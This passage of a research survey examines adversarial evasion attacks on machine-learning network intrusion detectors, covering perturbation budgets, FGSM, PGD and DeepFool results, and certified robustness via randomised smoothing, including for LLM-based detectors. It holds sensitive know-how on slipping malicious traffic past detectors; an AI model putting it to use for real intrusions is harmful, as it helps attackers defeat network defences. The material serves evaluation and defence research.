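FGSM changes each feature it can by the full budget, except where a value reaches the edge of its valid range. Many other attacks stop as soon as they fool the detector, so their changes may be much smaller than the budget allows. Some papers plot attack success against the measured size of the change, which is itself a result of the experiment.

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, measured it for attacks on the CAN bus, the network over which a car's control units exchange messages. Their attacker controls one device on this network and sends false sensor readings or commands. The aggregate perturbation (AP) takes the largest change to any signal in each malicious packet and averages it over all N malicious packets:

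$$AP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \tilde{x}_i \rVert_\infty$$

Here xᵢ is the original packet and x̃ᵢ is the altered one. The researchers divided each signal by the largest number its bits can represent, so a change of 0.02 in an eight-bit signal is about 5 steps out of 255. Since AP is an average, changing every packet by 0.02 gives the same AP as changing one packet in ten by 0.2.

The six detectors tested all learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. Two are autoencoders, networks that compress their input and try to reconstruct it. FFNN examines single packets, and CANdito examines windows of 40. The other four are short and long versions of two recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, that predict the next packet from the previous 39.

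Three algorithms altered the malicious packets. Decay BIM repeats FGSM with shrinking steps. L2 BIM follows the gradient itself, with steps of a fixed L2 length. DeepFool treats the detector's decision boundary as flat, estimates the distance to it and tries to move the packet just past it. All three stop once the detector misclassifies the packet, and none takes more than 50 steps.

The table gives white-box results for two kinds of malicious traffic inserted into recordings from a real car. "Fuzzy" packets contain random values, and "continuous" ones move a signal gradually to a random target. Each cell gives the share of malicious packets detected, with the AP in brackets.

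| Detector | Fuzzy, unaltered | Fuzzy, L2 BIM | Fuzzy, DeepFool | Continuous, unaltered | Continuous, L2 BIM | Continuous, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFNN | 92% | 43% (0.18) | 58% (0.19) | 43% | 7% (0.06) | 21% (0.04) |
| CANdito | 98% | 97% (0.00) | 89% (0.01) | 78% | 65% (0.00) | 68% (0.02) |
| Short LSTM | 89% | 66% (0.10) | 29% (0.79) | 63% | 17% (0.13) | 24% (0.25) |
| Long LSTM | 84% | 58% (0.13) | 24% (0.76) | 63% | 12% (0.13) | 23% (0.22) |
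| Short GRU | 90% | 69% (0.10) | 35% (0.70) | 62% | 14% (0.13) | 23% (0.25) |
| Long GRU | 91% | 69% (0.10) | 31% (0.76) | 62% | 17% (0.12) | 22% (0.26) |

DeepFool changed packets in fuzzy traffic far more than L2 BIM did and evaded the four predictors more often. It also changed packets in continuous traffic about twice as much as L2 BIM, but there it evaded the predictors less often. Decay BIM cut the predictors' detection of continuous traffic to between 41% and 45% with an AP of only 0.02 to 0.03.

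L2 BIM also lowered the predictors' detection rates on the other three attacks in these recordings. Detection fell from 51–56% to 15–19% at an AP of about 0.15 when the attacker drove a signal to zero. It fell from 54–69% to 16–22% at an AP of 0.08 when the attacker inserted old packets among current ones, and from 21–27% to 8–9% at an AP of about 0.05 when the attacker sent old packets in place of current ones.

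A second dataset contains attacks on a real car that falsify its engine speed or gear. All six detectors caught every unaltered malicious packet. Against the FFNN on engine speed, L2 BIM never evaded detection despite an AP of 0.68, whereas DeepFool cut detection to 15% with an AP that rounds to 0.00. The signals in this dataset are almost constant, so these results may not apply to more varied traffic.

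The attacker's knowledge affected the results more consistently than the size of the change did. The next table gives the AP and the fall in detection in percentage points, both averaged over all the attacks. In the last two rows, the attacker had to use a substitute model.

| What the attacker has | Decay BIM | L2 BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | 0.02, 7.8 | 0.08, 20.1 | 0.17, 30.9 |
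| The detector's training data | 0.02, 0.8 | 0.08, 5.7 | 0.17, 10.4 |
| Separate data from a similar car | 0.01, 2.0 | 0.05, 5.2 | 0.15, 10.4 |

When DeepFool used a substitute model trained on the detector's own data, its changes were the same average size as in the white-box setting but only a third as effective, because their direction was less useful.

Some altered packets were easier to detect than the originals. Longari and colleagues suggest that the changes made the attack more conspicuous. But in one case, where the attack drove a signal to zero, the predictors' detection rates rose by 12 to 17 points even though the AP rounds to zero, so part of the increase may come from differences between the test samples.

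### What could justify a maximum budget?

elShehaby and Matrawy carry the usual limit for images, that nobody should notice the change, over to intrusion detection, where ε limits how far each feature can move while the attack stays stealthy. But it isn't clear who would notice. *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) points out that the image definition fails for traffic, since inspecting it bit by bit is generally impractical. Even for images, the norms are only a rough guide to what people see. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives the example of a rotated picture, which can be far from the original in the usual norms although it shows the same thing.

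The perturbation budget ε measures only how far a flow has moved from its original values. The defender never sees those values, so whether the flow stands out depends on how its new values compare with benign traffic. A flow stretched from two milliseconds to 1.2 seconds has grown 600-fold, but it may look ordinary among benign flows that last one or two seconds. A much smaller change could produce a value that no benign flow has.

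One better-founded limit is what the attacker controls. Zaro lets the attacker decide what her own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers, so he holds fixed the features that describe the server's responses. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) also divides features by whether the attacker can change them, but it lets her change the number of packets coming back. That makes sense if she controls both ends of the connection, as she might with malware that reports to her own server, but it is harder to defend if she is attacking somebody else's server.

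Attackers can also be limited to changing a feature in one direction. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020) requires that delays never become negative and that the attacker never removes packets from a connection. An L∞ budget allows equal movement up and down, so part of it may be unusable. In the study of malware communication, FGSM got 58.8% of malicious flows past the detector when it could increase or decrease their duration, but 35.5% when it could only increase it.

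Another limit on a perturbation is that the attack must still work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that changes to malware may not need to be small, as long as the malware keeps its behaviour and evades detection. In network traffic, how much can change depends on the attack. Someone guessing passwords at a tenth of the original speed can still get in, given enough time, but a flood at a tenth of its rate may no longer overload its target.

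Properly testing whether altered traffic still works requires replaying it and observing what it does, which is impossible when a dataset lacks the original packets. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* instead keeps features within bounds observed for the same class of attack. This is a reasonable substitute, though it doesn't prove that a particular altered flow would work.

In the automotive study's continuous attacks, the altered signal often ended up close to what the car would have sent anyway. These packets evaded detection but had almost the same effect as no attack. A success rate that counts them overstates the danger, however small their AP.

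A third possible limit is whether other defences can detect the altered traffic. The NIDSGAN paper gives this as a reason for restricting the L2 norm, because statistical detectors can generally detect large changes more easily. An evaluator could test this directly by running a second detector on the altered flows, with both detectors set to the same false-positive rate. The maximum budget would then depend on each network's defences.

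### The same ε on four scales

The table below applies the same nominal budgets to one feature, flow duration. The statistics are invented except for the multipliers, which are Zaro's medians (the one for ε = 0.01 follows from his other medians). Durations range from 0 to 120 seconds with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the average benign flow lasts 10 seconds. The first three rows give the longest duration the budget allows, and the last row gives the duration the attack produces. Min–max scaling allows the largest change to the short flow, and logarithmic scaling allows the largest change to the long flow.

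| Scale | 2 ms flow, ε = 0.01 | 2 ms flow, ε = 0.05 | 2 ms flow, ε = 0.2 | 2 ms flow, ε = 0.5 | 60 s flow, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 1.2 s | 6.0 s | 24 s | 60 s | 84 s |
| Standardised | 0.30 s | 1.5 s | 6.0 s | 15 s | 66 s |
| Standardised logarithm | 2.1 ms | 2.4 ms | 3.8 ms | 10 ms | 114 s |
| Fraction of the way to the benign average | 0.10 s | 0.50 s | 2.0 s | 5.0 s | 50 s |

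## Why does success rise with the budget, and why can it level off or fall?

Evaluators can calculate the attack success curve for a linear detector from its weights and the flows in the test set, without running an attack. Most other detectors have no such formula, so evaluators have to search for changes that evade detection. The search can miss some of these changes, so a measured curve may level off or fall because of the search rather than the detector.

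### The curve of a linear detector

A linear detector, such as the logistic regression in the password-guessing example or a linear support vector machine, compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists support vector machines among the most successful learning techniques in intrusion detection and related security tasks.

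Let s be the amount by which a malicious flow's sum exceeds the threshold. The best attack moves each feature i by ε against the sign of its weight wᵢ, which lowers the sum by ε times the weight's absolute value. If C is the set of features she can change, the flow's minimum evasion budget is

$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{s}{\sum_{i \in C} |w_i|}$$

The success rate at any ε is the share of flows whose minimum evasion budget is ε or less, so the success curve is the cumulative distribution of these minimum budgets. This holds for every detector if the attack is perfect, but the formula for the budgets works only for linear detectors.

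Suppose a detector has weights of 2, −1 and 1, and the weighted sums of ten malicious flows exceed its threshold by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The absolute weights add up to 4, so a budget of 0.1 per feature can lower each sum by 0.4. This lets four of the ten flows evade detection, a success rate of 40%. If the attacker cannot change the third feature, the same budget lowers each sum by only 0.3, and the success rate drops to 30%.

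| Budget ε | All three features | First and second only | Second and third only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Losing the first feature shrinks the attacker's maximum score reduction twice as much as losing the third, because the first feature's weight is twice as large. A lower decision threshold also makes evasion harder. If the operator lowers it by 0.1, every minimum budget in the first column's setting rises by 0.025, and the whole curve moves to the right.

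The curve rises steadily here only because the flows are evenly spaced, but automated attacks often produce many nearly identical connections. If eight of the ten flows exceeded the threshold by exactly 0.4, those eight would evade at ε = 0.1 and none of them would at 0.099. An evaluator who tested budgets of 0.05 and 0.15 would see a sudden jump. The jump would mostly reflect how similar the test flows are, but the evaluator might mistake it for a weakness at a particular budget.

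### Limits on how far features can move

The formula assumes that features can move as far as the budget allows. With min–max scaling, however, they normally have to stay between 0 and 1. Let rᵢ be how far feature i can move in the useful direction before it reaches the end of its range. The largest reduction in the sum is then

$$\sum_{i \in C} |w_i| \min(\varepsilon, r_i)$$

The flow that exceeds the threshold by 0.7 might have scaled features of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.90. The detector adds a constant of 0.3 and alerts on sums above zero. Without range limits, the flow's minimum budget would be 0.7 divided by 4, or 0.175. But the first feature, which affects the sum most, can fall by only 0.10. At ε = 0.10, the attacker has lowered the sum by 0.4 and can't lower that feature any further. Changing the other two lowers the sum half as fast as changing all three, so removing the remaining 0.3 takes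 another 0.15, for a total budget of 0.25.

If she also cannot change the third feature, this flow never evades detection. The first feature can lower the sum by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 0.3, which leaves the sum 0.2 above the threshold at any budget. Flows like this one keep the success rate below 100% however large the budget. In the table, fixed features alone raised the budget needed, but every curve still reached 100%. Preventing a flow from evading at any budget takes both fixed features and range limits.

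Range limits alone cannot make true success level off below 100% if the detector classifies at least one record within the range as benign. At ε = 1 on a min–max scale, an attacker who can change every feature can turn any malicious flow into a copy of that record, so true success is 100% for any type of detector. If a measured curve levels off at 70% in this setting, the search failed to find perturbations that work for the other 30% of flows.

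The same reasoning gives a quick check at smaller budgets. If some record that the detector passes as benign lies within 0.2 of a malicious flow in every feature, the flow's minimum evasion budget is at most 0.2. An attack that fails on this flow at ε = 0.2 has missed a solution already in the dataset. Copying a benign record may stop the intrusion from working, but an L∞ budget allows it.

### Why a perfect attack cannot do worse with more budget

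A budget of ε allows every change that moves no feature by more than ε, so a larger budget allows all the changes that a smaller one does. If a change lets a flow evade detection at the smaller budget, the same change works at the larger one. A perfect attack's success rate therefore cannot fall as the budget grows.

The argument holds for any detector, as long as the evaluator keeps the detector, the decision threshold, the test flows and the other limits on the attacker the same at every budget. If measured success still falls as the budget grows, the search has failed to find successful changes that it was allowed to make, and the detector has not become more robust.

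The same argument applies when the attacker can change more features. An attacker who can change timing as well as volume can always leave the timing alone, so a perfect attack can't do worse with the larger set of features.

When ε sets the exact size of a change rather than its maximum, a larger ε doesn't include the smaller changes. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, for example, an ε of 0.2 moves a flow exactly a fifth of the way to the benign average, and the attack can't stop at a tenth. A larger ε can therefore move a flow through a benign region and out the other side, so success may fall because of the detector itself. The same is true of an experiment that multiplies every duration by a fixed factor.

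### How a search misses changes that work

The simplest reason measured success can fall is that the attack overshoots. Suppose a detector uses one feature and classifies values from 0.35 to 0.50 as benign. A malicious flow at 0.30 has a minimum budget of 0.05. A single full-size FGSM step upward succeeds for any ε between 0.05 and 0.20, but at ε = 0.25 it lands on 0.55, which the detector flags. If all the test flows were at 0.30, measured success would rise to 100% and then drop to zero, while true success would stay at 100% because the larger budget still allows a smaller step.

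Trying several step sizes up to the limit helps, but the attack may miss sizes that work if they are too far apart. Espindola and colleagues found that fewer records evaded detection beyond ε = 0.05 when FGSM could change both timing and volume features. Their version of FGSM searches in increments of ε/30, so it checks every 0.0017 at ε = 0.05 but only every 0.0033 at ε = 0.10. At the larger budget, it skips half the sizes it tried at ε = 0.05 and would miss any record that evades only at one of them. This coarser grid is a plausible cause of the decline, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

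The search also did worse when it could change more features. At ε = 0.1, FGSM got 3,467 of 4,788 records past the detector by changing only volume features, but 2,910 when it could change timing features as well. The volume-only changes were still allowed in the second case, so FGSM missed at least 557 possible evasions.

Iterative attacks can fail to use their full budget. In the same study, PGD made a single run of 30 steps, each of size ε/30, starting from the original record. A feature can reach the edge of the budget only if all 30 steps move it in the same direction. If the gradient changes sign after ten steps, the other 20 leave the feature only a third of the way to the opposite edge. More steps would let the attack correct for such reversals, and restarts from random points would let it try other paths. On timing features, this PGD did slightly worse than FGSM, with 2,872 evasions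 against 2,942.

A transfer attack can go in the wrong direction from the start. Suppose an attacker's substitute for the three-feature detector has weights of 2, 1 and 1, with the wrong sign on the second feature. She lowers all three features, but lowering the second raises the real detector's sum. The sum therefore falls by 2ε instead of 4ε, and success at ε = 0.1 is 20% instead of 40%. If the substitute has the wrong sign on the first feature instead, the three effects cancel out and success is zero at every budget. On a neural network, the error in direction can also grow with distance, so a larger step may undo what a smaller one achieved.

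Counting evasions found at smaller budgets as successes at larger ones removes the dip from a curve, but the search may still miss evasions at every budget. Starting each search from the best change found at the previous budget is better, because the attack can then build on that change.

### Flat scores

A gradient-based search can also stall because of rounding. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of 20 into a score about two billionths below 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The gradient computed from that rounded score can be zero. When it is, FGSM has no direction to follow and leaves the record unchanged at any budget, so the measured curve levels off even though the detector may be easy to evade. Calculating the gradient from the weighted sum avoids this problem. That fix doesn't work for decision trees, because their scores are constant between split points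 even without rounding.

A detector's score can also be flat because it depends only on features the attacker cannot change. This kind of flatness does protect the detector, since no search will find an evasion. Both kinds look the same on a success curve, but a black-box search that needs no gradients can sometimes tell them apart. If it succeeds where the gradient attack stalled, the plateau arose because the gradient attack missed evasions that exist.

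### Bounds from attacks and certificates

As with FGSM, the measured success rate of any attack is only a lower bound on the true success rate at that budget, because a failed attempt shows only that this search found no working change. This is also true of white-box attacks, since a better attack might succeed where they fail. Biggio and Roli describe white-box attacks as giving empirical upper bounds on how much a detector's performance degrades, but they are comparing attackers with different knowledge. An attacker who knows less should not do more damage than one who knows everything and searches equally well.

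Establishing a maximum attack success rate requires certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change to a given flow alters the detector's output. The size of the change a certificate covers is called the certified radius. If certificates cover 70% of the flows that the detector classifies correctly, no attack within the certified budget can succeed on more than 30% of them. The remaining 30% may or may not be vulnerable. For a linear detector without range limits, the minimum and maximum success rates are equal because the formula gives the exact smallest budget needed to attack each flow successfully.

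### Certified radii from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for detectors that are too complicated to analyse directly. The defender makes many copies of a flow record, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features of each copy, and runs the detector on all of them. The smoothed detector's answer is the one that most copies receive. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives this answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm of R or less can alter the smoothed detector's answer, where

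$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 98%.

The formula covers the worst case, which is a linear detector. As the record moves, its noisy copies move with it and some cross the detector's boundary. The answer loses its majority soonest if the boundary is flat and the record moves straight towards it. For a flat boundary, R is exactly the distance from the record to the boundary.

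For example, if a flow exceeds the three-feature detector's threshold by 0.4 and σ is 0.25, the noise gives the weighted sum a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(2² + 1² + 1²), or 0.61, so about 74% of the copies stay above the threshold. The certified radius is 0.163 in the L2 norm. Moving k features by ε each gives a change with an L2 norm of ε√k, so with three features the certificate covers an L∞ budget of up to 0.163/√3, or 0.094. The flow's true minimum evasion budget is 0.1, so the certified budget is valid but slightly low.

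The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, and so uses a lower bound that is very probably below the true value. With 200 copies and 99.9% confidence, this bound is at most 0.966, even if the vote is unanimous. With σ = 0.25, the radius then cannot exceed 0.456, however robust the detector is. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

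The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so an operator who certifies a flow this way but then runs the original model on single, noise-free records has no guarantee. Running the smoothed detector requires classifying every flow hundreds or thousands of times.

### What researchers have certified on traffic

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to three systems that analyse traffic. Equal noise in every feature suits images better than flow records, where one feature may tolerate far more noise than another. BARS therefore learns how much noise each feature should get. Each feature has its own radius, which is how far it can move if all the others stay the same, and BARS reports the average over features. A flow that the smoothed detector misclassifies counts as zero.

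One of the systems, ACID, is a neural network that sorts traffic into known classes. The table gives its average radii for three kinds of malicious traffic. One version of BARS keeps Gaussian noise but learns a separate noise level for each feature, while the other also learns the shape of the noise distribution.

| Malicious traffic | Equal noise | Learned levels | Learned shapes, fast approximation | Learned shapes, exact calculation |
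|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 | 0.069 |
| Denial-of-service flood | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.074 |
| Botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 | 0.205 |

Learned shapes give the largest radii, but only with a fast approximation of the Gaussian function. With the exact function, the radii are less than half as large and fall below those for equal noise. The theorem for learned shapes is also weaker than an ordinary certificate, because it compares the original flow under one noise distribution with the altered flow under a second one that depends on the alteration. A real detector would have to choose its noise without knowing the alteration. Learned levels don't have this problem, but their gains over equal noise are smaller, at 15% to 21%.

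None of these averages is an L∞ budget. For example, with equal noise across 80 features, a radius of 0.141 would cover a change of only about 0.016 in every feature at once. Wang and colleagues also certified only traffic that Kitsune, a detector that learns from normal traffic alone, judged benign. Those radii describe how easily noise could cause a false alarm, so they put no limit on evasion.

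The researchers also retrained ACID on noisy records and attacked it with changes of up to 0.2 per feature. Before retraining, PGD got all of the FTP password-guessing flows past it. After retraining with learned noise shapes, PGD succeeded on only 40%, but an attack that uses a trained generator succeeded on 85%. Both attacks had the same limit, so at least 85% of the flows could still evade ACID within that limit.

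The results in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) convert directly to an L∞ budget. Li certified two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, that classify flow records written as text. The method adds noise only to features that attackers set directly, such as ports, flags and the sizes of packets they send. These are 14 of 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. To cover an L∞ budget of ε = 0.05, a flow needs a certified radius of 0.05 times the square root of the number of noised features, which is 0.187, 0.250 and 0.260 respectively.

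The last column of the next table, which follows from the two before it, gives the largest share of correctly classified flows on which any attack could succeed at ε = 0.05. An attack succeeds if the model assigns the flow to any wrong class.

| Dataset and model | Correct | Correct and certified at ε = 0.05 | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 82% | 69.4% | about 15% |
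| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 79% | 55.0% | about 30% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 88% | 65.0% | about 26% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 83% | 65.5% | about 21% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 70% | 64.9% | about 7% |

These results depend heavily on training. At a radius of 0.05, LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 was correct and certified on 76% of flows when trained with noisy records, but on only 20.6% when trained without them. On RT-IoT2022, the standard recipe of two noisy copies per training record left only 3% to 4% certified at ε = 0.05. The figures in the table come from a recipe with four copies per record. A low certified share may therefore mean only that the model is unstable under noise, and it doesn't show that an attacker could find a change that works.

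Li also ran a transfer attack on the smoothed detectors. At ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 8.6% of the flows that Qwen3 had classified correctly on CIC-IDS-2018. The attack gives a lower bound on the true success rate and the certificates give an upper bound, which places the rate between roughly 9% and 30%. This range is approximate because the attack test used votes of 20 noisy copies instead of 200. At ε = 0.15, the attack again succeeded on 8.6%, but a certificate would need a radius of 0.56, and the maximum for 200 copies and σ = 0.25 is 0.456. The upper bound at this budget is therefore 100%, so the unchanged attack result is not evidence that the detector is robust to the larger budget.

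For LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021, the transfer attack's success rate fell from 1.6% at ε = 0.05 to zero at 0.15. The test was small, so the drop is probably only one or two flows, but an attack that always found the best perturbation within its budget would still have succeeded on them at 0.15.

On HIKARI-2021, both models had a median certified radius of 0.456, the maximum possible with 200 copies. At least half of the certified flows therefore had a unanimous vote, and their radii might have been larger with more copies. With 1,000 copies, the maximum would be about 0.62. At a small radius of 0.05, however, going from 200 to 1,000 copies raised the certified share by at most 4.1 percentage points.

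On CIC-IDS-2018, the certificates don't cover an attacker who guesses passwords more slowly, because the 14 features don't include timing. The tests used only 120 to 168 flows per dataset. It is also unclear what ε = 0.05 means in physical units, because the paper describes its features as standardised in one place and as scaled by their range in another.

Restricting the noise to attacker-controlled features did not always help. When the training noise matched the certification noise, LLaMA3 did better with restricted noise than with noise in every feature on CIC-IDS-2018 (76% against 57% at a radius of 0.05), but worse on HIKARI-2021 (82% against 99%). The certificates for noise in every feature also cover changes to more features.

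Some changes to traffic don't fit a limit on separate features. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, considers attackers who lengthen packets, add delays and insert dummy packets. A single dummy packet can change the packet count, the byte count and several timing features at once, so a certificate of robustness to small, independent changes in a flow record may not cover it.

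## How small a change defeats neural network detectors?

In one study, neural network detectors that catch more than 99% of unaltered attacks missed most of them after a change of 0.003 per scaled feature. In other studies, such detectors still caught most attacks after changes of 0.5 or more. Differences between the detectors explain only part of this spread. The studies also scaled features differently, let the attacker change different ones, and used methods of very different quality for altering attacks.

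### From a few thousandths to a few hundredths

*Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque, 2023) used the smallest perturbation, ε = 0.003. Its detector, a network with four hidden layers trained on part of CIC-IDS2017, missed 122 of 47,667 malicious test records (about 0.3%) before the attack. An FGSM attack that could change every feature raised that to 35,354 (74%).

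PGD with the same ε raised the misses only slightly further, to 35,966. The researchers report a step size of 10, more than 3,000 times ε, so each step reaches the edge of the allowed range and PGD loses the benefit of small steps.

It is unclear how small a change 0.003 is, because the paper describes standardised features in one place and min–max scaling in another. The researchers say they chose this value after trying several, but they report results for no other, so a smaller one might have worked nearly as well.

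Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested budgets up to 0.04 and restricted the attacker much more. They used two days of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic with min–max scaling. Their detector uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error from rewards that depend on whether it labels each record correctly. It works much like an ordinary classifier because the records arrive in random order and the value of the next one counts for only a thousandth as much as the current reward. Its accuracy on unaltered traffic was 99.78%.

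The attacker could change five of the 76 features: the flow's duration, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. The researchers recalculated eight others, such as packets per second, and held the remaining 63 fixed. Changing the replies as well as the requests assumes that the attacker controls both ends of the connection. The researchers state no limit on how far the recalculated features may move. For example, a two-millisecond flow with two forward packets has a rate of 1,000 forward packets per second, but making the flow 1.2 seconds longer reduces the rate to below two.

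Zhang and colleagues' main attack uses a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to every flow. The algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through about 600 training records. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the detector's classification of a record, the algorithm adds an FGSM step towards "benign" and then cuts the total perturbation back to the allowed limit.

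By ε = 0.010, this attack made the detector miss about 20% of malicious flows, as did FGSM and BIM, an iterated form of FGSM. All three reached only about 40% at the largest budgets. The researchers then changed the universal attack's objective. Their strongest version makes the detector's output for the altered flow resemble its output for the perturbation alone, so that the perturbation outweighs the original flow. Below ε = 0.010 it did no better than the others, making the detector miss 16% to 20% of malicious flows, but the miss rate rose to about 70% by 0.025 and 90% at 0.030. Four universal attacks with objectives from earlier work ended at miss rates of about 45% or 75%.

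An attacker who tailors the change to each flow could also use the universal change. The best possible tailored attack would therefore get at least 90% of flows past the detector at ε = 0.030, so FGSM and BIM found fewer than half of the possible evasions.

The strongest attack's curve rises steeply twice, with flatter stretches between. The data contain only three types of attack, so groups of similar flows may be crossing the detector's decision boundary together. Results by attack type would show whether this is the reason, but Zhang and colleagues don't give them.

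### More layers, more features

elShehaby and Matrawy found deeper networks easier to evade in their experiments. They trained five networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, standardised its 78 features and let FGSM change all of them. The table gives the percentage of malicious flows each network detected.

| Hidden layers | ε = 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 70.0 |
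| 2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 88.5 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 95.6 | 43.1 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 53.9 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 59.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

The results without an attack don't predict these differences. At ε = 0.10, the deepest network detects no malicious flows, but its accuracy is 80% because four fifths of the test flows are benign.

Depth may not be the only cause, because the networks with four and five hidden layers also include a layer of 512 neurons, while no layer in the others has more than 128. The four-layer network also broke the trend by doing better than the three-layer one at 0.08 and 0.10. The paper gives one set of results per network, and Zaro's results varied enough between random seeds to show that a single training run can be misleading.

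The published precision and recall also imply that false alarms became rarer as ε grew, whereas FGSM as the paper defines it should have made them more common by pushing benign flows towards an alert. The attack may instead have pushed all flows towards the benign class, in which case the detection rates above still measure evasion.

The same architectures behaved differently on images of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 35% with one hidden layer and 43% to 50% with more. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that an image's 784 pixels give the attacker enough freedom to fool even a shallow network, while extra layers matter more with 78 traffic features. Their experiment can't confirm this, because images and traffic differ in much more than the number of inputs.

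elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, followed this up with about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the dataset. Average attack success rose with depth for FGSM, BIM and PGD alike, so the finding doesn't depend on a one-step attack. Success also generally rose with the number of features, up to 123. The exception was at the low end, where detectors with 12 features were easier to evade than those with 30 at ε = 0.1 and 0.3. With one hidden layer, the 12-feature detector also missed 5.4% of unaltered attacks, compared with 0.1% for the 30-feature one.

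The activation function, the rule that converts a neuron's input into its output, also affected attack success. Networks with ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, resisted the attacks better than networks with two smoother functions. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking. ReLU's gradient is zero wherever its output is zero, which gives the attack less information about how to change the input. As in other cases where the search stalls, changes that evade the detector may still exist.

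### One step or forty

Since FGSM takes only one step, the detection rates in the table above are probably too optimistic. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* gives an idea of how much more effective a repeated attack can be, because it tests two neural networks against both FGSM and 40 steps of PGD. The attacks could change all 30 standardised features of ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic among internet-connected devices.

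The researchers call one network a CNN (convolutional neural network), but it consists of six fully connected layers. The other is an LSTM, which here receives each flow record as a single step rather than as a sequence. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| ε | "CNN", FGSM | "CNN", PGD | LSTM, FGSM | LSTM, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 0.01 | 95.5 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 68.6 |
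| 0.05 | 56.1 | 45.3 | 58.3 | 49.0 |
| 0.10 | 49.5 | 28.7 | 51.3 | 29.6 |

PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every budget. Against the LSTM at ε = 0.01, FGSM lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points and PGD by 31. The CNN is much more accurate than the LSTM at 0.01, but the LSTM is slightly more accurate at 0.05 and 0.10 under both attacks. The paper recommends the CNN because its accuracy declines more consistently, but the researchers used only one random seed, so the differences of one to four points at 0.05 and 0.10 may be due to chance.

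These figures are not evasion rates, because the detectors sort flows into 12 classes, 11 of them malicious, and can mistake one malicious class for another. Benign flows make up 27% of the test set, and the adversarial attacks alter those as well. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the CNN misclassified 14.6% of all flows. Even if every error were a malicious flow passing as benign, that would be only 20% of the malicious flows. At ε = 0.10, accuracy was 28.7%, so the share of malicious flows that passed as benign could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

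Detection of some attack types suffered much more than detection of others. The F1 score for reconnaissance, in which an intruder scans for weaknesses, fell by up to 78%, compared with as little as 0.04% for password guessing under similar conditions. The researchers link this to a robustness score they call CLEVER, which was below 1.5 for several reconnaissance classes and above 8.0 for password guessing. However, they calculate the score as the average distance between 100 samples of the same class. This calculation doesn't use the detector or any other class, so it can't show how close the samples lie to the detector's boundary.

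### The detector that seemed to withstand 0.8

An earlier study suggested that neural detectors could tolerate much larger changes. In *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on ten features of Bot-IoT, a dataset from a simulated network of smart devices. They scaled the features from −1 to 1 and ran FGSM on all ten, with ε from 0 to 1. In a version they call targeted, accuracy and precision barely changed until ε reached 0.8, which is 40% of each feature's range.

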